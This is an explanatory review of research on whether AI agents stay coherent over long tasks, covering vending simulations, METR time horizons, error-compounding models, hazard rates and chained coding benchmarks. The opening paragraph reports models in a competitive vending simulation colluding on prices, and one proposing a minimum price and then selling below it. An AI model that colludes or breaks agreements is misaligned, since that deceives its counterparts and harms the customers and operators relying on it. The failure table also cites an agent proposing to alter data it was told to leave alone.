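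In a competitive version, several models each run a vending machine and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This balance isn't comparable with that of a model running a machine alone, because rivals take customers and can fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have contradicted itself, but it could equally have been sticking to its goal of making money.

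*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It put one model in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with a catalogue of 1,372 products and customer demand based on real sales records. Orders take three days to arrive, stock expires, and each visit to a machine costs money. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, ran in the Pi agent program with compaction and a permanent notebook. Four of them made less money than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock.

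Part of this is probably a failure of coherence, which a rule-based program avoids because it can't forget its rules. Shi and colleagues found that the models had trouble managing the stock they had committed to and turning feedback into better policies. But the models also had to estimate demand at 20 sites and decide which visits were worth paying for, so even a perfectly coherent model could order too much stock.

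### Seven ways for a long task to fail

A profit figure can't separate these causes, so Wang and colleagues sorted failed runs by type. They started with short tasks, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. In more than 3,100 runs, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

As tasks got longer, the success rate held steady or declined slowly at first, then fell sharply. On web tasks it collapsed after only a little lengthening, while database and operating-system tasks could be lengthened more before it fell. Part of the drop is due to compounding, because a task made of three smaller ones fails if any of the three fails.

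Wang and colleagues distinguish seven types of failure, and a single run can have several. They consider the last three in this table specific to long tasks, and the others common in tasks of any length.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The world changes, or the model misses a change | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
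| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the model takes in only part of it | Asked for the "mismatching" bowl, a robot uses the matching one |
| False assumption | The model treats a guess as fact | An agent invents a column name that many databases have |
| Planning | The steps are wrong or in the wrong order | An agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The model stops following a rule that is still in its context window | An agent told to leave the payments data alone later proposes to alter it |
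| History error accumulation | Later work builds on an early mistake | One table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
| Memory limitation | The information is no longer in the context window | Early notices about who owns which files have dropped out |

For coherence over time, the difference between catastrophic forgetting and memory limitation is especially useful. In both cases the agent breaks an old rule, but a larger window could only help with the second. ("Catastrophic forgetting" usually means something else in machine learning, namely the loss of an old skill during training on a new one.)

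A language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 40 failed runs, it agreed well with a human expert (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the types are somewhat hard to tell apart.

Environment, instruction, planning and history errors made up 72.5% of the failures. False assumptions, forgetting and memory limits made up the other 27.5%, which suggests that most of the failures would remain even if models remembered everything. Wang and colleagues also state that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but these percentages can't support that claim because they pool short and long tasks.

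### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve can be written as:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

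Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person 3 hours. The hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Opus figure is more informative. That figure is about 200 times METR's 3.5-minute estimate for GPT-4, from March 2023.

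In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) accept that METR has measured roughly exponential growth but decline to call it a law. They consider it unsettled whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether benchmark results carry over to messier work.

Such growth would be hard to achieve if models constantly lost track of their goals. Still, it is indirect evidence about coherence, because METR measures whether the task succeeds. A model can fail because it lacks the skill, or contradict itself several times and still succeed by fixing the mistakes before the end. The time a task takes a person is also a loose guide to how much a model has to keep track of. An engineer might spend a day finding a bug that takes one line to fix, while an hour of wedding planning could involve a hundred facts about which guests can't sit together.

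The models also work inside a wrapper, and Chen and colleagues report that the wrapper, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. They list how much each contributes to the agent's ability as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. A longer time horizon could therefore come from a more coherent model, a more skilful one, or a better wrapper.

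## Are failures on long tasks just small errors adding up?

A model that makes occasional mistakes will fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, even if it never loses track of anything. So before we blame failures on lost coherence, we need to know how many ordinary mistakes would cause by themselves.

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$. Suppose also that $p$ is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at any other, and that nobody repairs anything. The chance of $n$ correct steps in a row is then $p^n$. To find the horizon length $H$, the number of steps at which this chance has dropped to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

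$$H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, it is about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

### Two conclusions from one formula

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models have no long-term future because their errors compound. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. If $e$ were one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The Japanese wiki page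 *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong") reproduces his posts. In them he accepts that training can make $e$ smaller, but says that removing the problem would take a model that doesn't write token by token. In September 2025 he repeated that token-by-token models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, though it barely changes the score on a test of short questions. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to stall while the length of feasible tasks keeps doubling.

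The two conclusions are compatible because LeCun holds the error rate fixed as the output grows, while Sinha and colleagues let the rate fall. The practical question is whether it can fall far enough for the outputs people want. To have an even chance of writing 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, without an error, a model must average no more than one error per 185,000 tokens. GPT-5's short stories in ConStory-Bench came surprisingly close, with one detected contradiction per 100,000 or more tokens. But that count leaves out the many contradictions the checker missed, as well as other kinds of error, which LeCun's $e$ includes.

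### Are the assumptions true?

Some steps are harder than others. In a story where Anna walks to the cellar, most of the tokens are safe, and the risk lies in the few that establish who has the key. Within a single task, though, this makes little difference to the overall chance of success. A hundred steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a 37% chance, while ninety steps that always succeed and ten that each succeed 90% of the time give 35%.

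Differences *between* tasks matter much more. Suppose the model's step accuracy is 100% on half the tasks in a test and 98% on the other half, for an average of 99%. At 300 steps, the formula with $p = 0.99$ predicts 5% success, but the true figure is 50%, because the model still completes all the easy tasks. The success rate drops and then levels off as the number of steps grows, even though the chance of an error at each step stays the same within each task.

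The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues find that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors. This can't affect the chance of an error-free run, which depends only on steps taken before any error occurs, but it does affect any task that can survive a mistake. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

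A model can also repair its errors. It can't delete a token, but it can write "no, that's wrong" in its reasoning, and a coding agent can run its tests and fix the bugs they reveal. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and immediately corrects 90% of those errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, though its chance of success still approaches zero as tasks get longer.

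The chance of success doesn't go to zero if the agent can fix old mistakes and only the final state counts. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of breaking a working program and a 10% chance of repairing a broken one. Over a long run, the program works 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, and adding more steps doesn't lower that figure. So LeCun's formula fits a novel written in a single pass, where an error like Anna's green eyes stays on the page, much better than it fits a program under continual repair. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes the same distinction. The algebra is correct, but it is an open question whether errors in trained systems remain independent and unrecoverable when a program checks their output.

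For some tasks the simple formula fits well anyway. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares geometric decay ($p^n$), a straight line and a threshold on data from 10,664 runs. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were almost perfect up to some critical length and then failed, which a constant error rate can't produce. The kind of task affected the rate of decay almost as much as the model did. But comparing geometric decay with only two alternatives is a fairly weak test, and a curve with a slowly changing error rate might have fitted even better.

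### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into neat steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted minutes instead. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, took METR's data on software tasks and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

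$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

where $h$ is METR's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about three times.

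Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard rises ($k > 1$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or falls ($k < 1$) as a task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $k$ was below 1 for every model, and usually around 0.6. This roughly agrees with METR's ratios, since a Weibull curve makes the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon when $k$ is between 0.82 and 0.63. For people $k$ was 0.37, so a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

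If an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next hour the longer it has run without failing (a falling hazard), that would suggest it isn't gradually losing track of its work, since doing so should make failure more likely with each hour.

But we can't tell from a success curve what happens inside a task. Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce any curve of the type METR fits, as long as the curve is not too steep. This is the same effect as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote in 2025.

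Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because both require two hours without failure. A rising hazard makes success at the two-hour task less likely, because the second hour is riskier than the first, and a falling hazard makes it more likely. In METR's data, no model showed statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. Three of the five models with enough data showed a rise, but none of ten did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

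Even a rise would be ambiguous, because Zhao has to assume that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even if no agent lost track of anything. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same task at several lengths. For now, the half-life is a useful rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but not for high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and the data can't show which is right.

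### The horizon residual

In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), the best of nine models solved only 18.5% of 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own code. This could be a failure of coherence or just small errors adding up. An agent that got each step right 84% of the time, with no other weakness, would complete only about 17% of ten-step chains.

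In July 2026, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, proposed a way to do so. Divide the task into stages that a program can check, and run the same agent on each stage separately, from a starting point at which all the earlier stages are correctly done. If $q_i$ is its success rate on stage $i$, multiply these rates to predict success on the whole task, then compare the prediction with what happens in full runs:

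$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

They call $\Gamma$ the horizon residual. It is zero if results on the separate stages correctly predict the result of the full run, positive if the full run goes worse than predicted, and negative if it goes better, perhaps because the agent learns something on the way.

In their example, an agent makes four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time. The predicted success rate for all four is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If the agent manages all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is $\ln(0.41/0.10)$, about 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. The residual divides into one term per stage. If the terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the third repair has the largest shortfall, and its success rate falls from 80% to about 44% in runs that get that far. The cause could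 still be an earlier edit that did no visible harm until then.

Measuring a residual takes many runs. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate error formula gives a range of 0.5 to 2.3 for this residual. The result also depends on the choice of starting points. Telling the agent what each stage should achieve gives it information that it lacks in a full run, and two reasonable choices of starting points could produce residuals of opposite sign.

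### Building on one's own code

Software projects are a good place to look for such effects, because researchers can restore the code to any earlier state and test it again. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. Agents attempted the milestones separately, starting from the developers' code, and also continuously, building on their own earlier code. Scores were above 80% for separate milestones, but the best continuous score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it attempted the milestones separately and 21.1% when it attempted them continuously.

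It would be tempting to put 80% and 38% into the formula, but neither is a probability of success. For each milestone, the score is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, and precision, roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

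A typical milestone has about 17 new tests and over 6,000 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 100 old tests would score 26%, even though more than 98% of the old tests still passed. Agents fully completed at most 13.37% of milestones in the continuous setting. To get a residual, researchers would need to combine the probabilities of completing each milestone separately along each chain of dependent milestones, then compare the result with how often agents complete the same chains in full runs. They would also have to check that the milestones fit together, since an agent's valid solution to one may not match the code from which the next one starts.

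The gap does show that compounding doesn't fully explain the failures. Deng and colleagues score each milestone separately and average the results, so if earlier work had no effect on later work, the average would stay above 80% however many milestones there were. In the continuous runs, agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but they also broke old ones, and the damage built up. Some of the drop is probably the same damage counted repeatedly, because a test that starts failing early and keeps failing can lower the scores of later milestones too.

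*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a residual. The researchers collected 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted every bug twice, once in code with the real developers' fixes for the earlier bugs and once in code with the model's own earlier changes. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of bugs when working from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when working from their own changes.

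As expected, the first bug in a chain was equally easy whether the agent started each bug from correct code or from its own earlier work. By the third bug, GPT-5.5 fixed 75.9% when it started from correct code but 28.2% when it started from its own. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the basic set-up, 318 were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code.

The difference is much smaller for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own earlier code. Because the first figure comes from separate attempts at each stage of the same chains, it is close to the $P_{\text{expected}}$ that Peng and colleagues want. The residual would then be $\ln(20.0/17.0)$, or about 0.16, and with 100 chains, a difference of three chains could easily be noise.

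Both results make sense if most of the harm comes after an agent has already made a mistake. When every earlier fix has worked, the next bug is about as easy to fix as it would be starting from correct code. After one fix fails, later ones often fail too. Of the GPT-5.5 runs that fixed the third bug, roughly four in five had also fixed the first two. So on these short chains, $p^n$-style compounding predicts fairly well how often an agent gets everything right, but it badly underestimates how much goes wrong in the other runs.

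Not all of this is the agent's fault. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sometimes couldn't have known from the bug report what later tests would require. Where they could trace a failure to a single file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much. In one chain, the developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed because it relied on the developers' changes to the other three.

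Forgetting doesn't explain much of the drop either. When agents kept the full conversation from one bug to the next, their average rose only from 36.5% to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%, but the other six models gained little from remembering how they had written the faulty code.

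## What makes a model lose coherence as its output grows?

In ChainSWE, one failed fix often led to another, partly because the agent was then working with faulty code. A mistake might also affect the model directly, making further mistakes more likely even when the next task is no harder. Researchers have proposed three other causes of lost coherence: poor use of a long context, training to predict only the next token, and a limit on how many changes a model can track without writing them down. Chen and colleagues conclude that no theory yet combines such findings to predict how a model will degrade on long tasks, so the evidence comes from separate experiments on each cause.

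### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues, who drew the hopeful conclusion from the horizon formula, also tested whether step accuracy really stays constant over a task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total:

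$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

Here $k_t$ is the word at turn $t$ and $D[k_t]$ is its number. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the right answers are 12 and then 7. Each word determines what the model must do that turn, and the dictionary contains all the information it needs, so a model can't fail for lack of a plan or knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this test, answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

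A constant step accuracy of about 95% would produce the same result, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking whether the model had correctly updated its own last answer, even if that answer was wrong. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 50, and the next word is worth 7, 57 counts as correct. Under this rule an old error doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

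By turn 100, a conversation is longer and usually also contains more mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to control what share were wrong. When every earlier answer was right, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect called self-conditioning.

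Larger models handled length better. Given a correct history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still made more errors as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this rise in errors comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A model that has learned to write likely continuations will tend to make more mistakes when its history is full of them.

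Thinking stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same result. One possible reason is that the thinking models had learned through reinforcement learning to get answers right, rather than to continue the text. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided being influenced by those answers by ignoring them. That wouldn't work for writing a novel, where later chapters have to build on earlier ones.

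Removing part of the history helped ordinary models too. Gemma3 12B did much better when it saw only the most recent turns, which works here because the new total depends only on the last total and the next word. When told to recheck earlier totals, Gemma models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen's thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

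In another version of the task, the model receives all the words in one message and gives only the final total. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. No model tested without written reasoning got beyond six steps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

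Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. For example, an agent on a simulated shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The resemblance is loose, since an agent may also repeat a search because it has no better strategy.

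### Wrong drafts and failed searches

Later work suggests that thinking gives less protection when a model has to engage with the earlier mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 thinking models problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. In some runs the prompt also contained one or two wrong solutions, with an instruction to check each of them before writing a new one. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the percentage of correct answers changed as follows:

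| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Each model answered every problem 16 times, so GPT-5 gave 12 fewer correct answers out of 208 with one wrong draft. On another set of competition problems, it did slightly better with one wrong draft. So the effect is small and inconsistent in the strongest models, but large in several open ones.

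Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their scores. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that models shown a wrong draft produced solutions closer to it in structure than models that hadn't seen it did. The drafts came from other models, though, so the experiment measures the effect of bad work in the context rather than the effect of a model's own earlier output.

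A single error doesn't always do lasting damage. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by altering one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of the continuations and reached the right answer without mentioning it in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. That last figure was 43% when the continuations were classified by fixed rules instead of by a language model, so the exact split is uncertain.

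In web research, earlier failures can make an agent stop too soon. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models, including GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5-397B, as they searched for answers to hard questions. As searches grew longer, the agents more often gave up or settled on a wrong answer that they had described as uncertain, and they did so long before the context window was full.

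Xia and colleagues then had a language model label each step of GLM-4.7's searches as progress or struggle. Among searches of similar length, those with a larger share of struggle ended this way more often, and so did longer searches when the share of struggle was similar. Harder questions cause more struggle and longer searches, which could explain part of both patterns, but the agents also gave up on questions they usually answered correctly. A prompt to keep searching made almost no difference. On the BrowseComp benchmark, GLM-4.7's rate of such endings went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

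### Does a long context do harm by itself?

A model that can read a million tokens doesn't necessarily use them all equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models did worse when the information they needed was in the middle of a long input than when it was near either end. Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) reported a test of 18 models in which the position of a fact made no notable difference. But the task was simply to find a sentence hidden in unrelated text, and position may still matter in harder tasks. Laban and colleagues found that models still gave too little weight to the middle messages in the conversations they studied.

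Chroma did find that accuracy fell as the input grew, in every one of its experiments. In one, the model had to report the best writing advice that the author got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Accuracy declined faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. It also fell when the text included a similar sentence, such as one giving a college professor's advice to write every day. (Chroma develops retrieval systems, which pick out relevant passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long contexts.)

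A model may find the right passage and still answer wrongly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant text between them. When the input was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with spaces, and when they blocked the model's attention to the added tokens, so they concluded that length itself hurts performance.

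The effect was smaller in some stronger models. With 30,000 spaces in the middle, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic problems and 1 point on the exam questions, while Gemini gained 6 points on the arithmetic.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the content of the added text matters far more than its length, at least when a model has to find a fact. The argument starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Every earlier token $j$ gets a relevance score $s_j$. If the token that holds the needed fact has score $s^*$, its share of the attention is

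$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose that $e^{s^*}$ is 1,000. A thousand irrelevant tokens at 0.1 each add only 100 to the denominator, so the fact keeps 91% of the attention. Two near-copies of the fact add 1,000 each and cut its share to about a third.

Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of different lengths and asked for the code. With neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about other codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across five small models, the amount of attention left on the correct sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained 2–8%.

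Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river another code. But nothing in the set-up marks one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. A fairer test would ask for the latest value of something that changes. Liu cites earlier work in which accuracy on such questions fell towards zero as outdated values piled up. A story creates the same situation when a key passes from Anna to Ben and then to three other people, because the sentences about earlier holders stay in the context window after they stop being true.

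Liu also repeated the masking experiment. Hiding 32,000 tokens of filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention lowered its accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Masking leaves a long gap with no visible tokens between the positions of the fact and the question. Such gaps don't occur in training, so the drop doesn't show that length itself is harmful. The result comes from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, and it doesn't show whether length harms reasoning. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 59% to 36% when Liu added about 4,000 tokens of blank space.

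Results from two benchmarks suggest that length alone doesn't explain why models lose coherence. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several did quite well on the easier questions, but all did much worse as the questions became harder. In ConStory-Bench, contradictions typically appear within a few thousand words of the original fact.

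### Steps or context length?

If a long context is the main problem, then shortening it should help. A September 2026 study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite. The models had to keep several account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short string. Each problem came in three versions with the same number of operations. The result can be expressed as a change in the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

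| What the model saw | Odds of success after the number of steps doubled |
|---|---|
| One instruction per turn, with the full history | 0.64 times as high |
| One instruction per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | 0.50 times as high |
| All the instructions in one message | 0.67 times as high |

The decline was steepest with the shortened history. The difference between the other two versions was small enough to be due to chance. The study attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context.

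That conclusion is too strong. Shortening the context also removed some of the model's earlier work, and any mistake in the carried-over state would have spoiled the later steps. The result shows that removing history can do harm, but it doesn't show that a long context is harmless. In the running-sum task, by contrast, a model needed only the last answer, and removing the rest of the history helped.

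The study has other weaknesses. It has a single author, and its nine models were small or old by September 2026. They ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About a fifth of all runs contained an answer that the program couldn't read as a valid action, and this was more common in longer runs.

The study's projections to longer tasks are also unreliable. From a mean step accuracy of 0.61, it projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. These figures don't follow from the mean, since $0.61^8$ is about 2% and $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero. They could be averages over many models and tasks, some of which almost never fail.

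The measured decline is more useful than the projections. In a separate task, models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded at 2 steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. Across the study's long runs, mean step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. A growing context, accumulating errors or both could explain the fall.

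Shortening the context can help. When Xia and colleagues had their search agents summarise or discard old material, or hand parts of the search to sub-agents, Qwen3.5-397B's average accuracy rose from 54.4% to between 59.3% and 64.9%, depending on the method. The gain came partly from searching for longer, as the agents made about twice as many tool calls or more on BrowseComp. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which a model builds a website over many messages, found that Claude 4 Sonnet improved with a smaller context window, even one of only 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the long context fairly well but still had trouble with forgetting.

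These results are compatible if the effect of losing information depends on which information is lost. An agent can usually discard a web page that didn't answer its question, or look it up again, but it has to keep a bank balance that it still needs.

Even the newest models do worse when a task has more steps. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tested them on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it had scored on short sequences. The decline was smallest when Astra ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The test doesn't separate the effects of step count, context length and earlier errors, so it can't show which caused the decline.

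### Learning from other people's text

During pretraining and fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token from the correct text before it, a method called teacher forcing. In use, the model has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, a model trained only on correct totals has had little practice at detecting an error in its own last total.

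Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues, which proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and an approach that would need less is to put mistakes into the example texts and teach the model to correct them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simple artificial tasks and found no significant improvement. Even when a model identified its own error, it often wrote the same wrong answer again. The planted errors were too different from the models' own, which helps explain why training on a model's own attempts works better.

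Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, for some tasks, teacher forcing never teaches the model to choose the right next token. This problem is deeper than the one in the usual argument about compounding errors, which assumes that training has produced a model that is nearly always right about the next token. An outside program could catch that model's occasional mistakes and have it try again.

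Their example is a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading outwards from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from one to the other. Take two paths:

- Start → A → B → C
- Start → D → E → F

If the goal is F, the model should write Start, D, E, F. The only difficult choice is D, because it depends on where the path ends. During training, however, the model sees the correct D before it has to predict E, so it only has to find the connection that begins with D. It can then predict F the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans" shortcut, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

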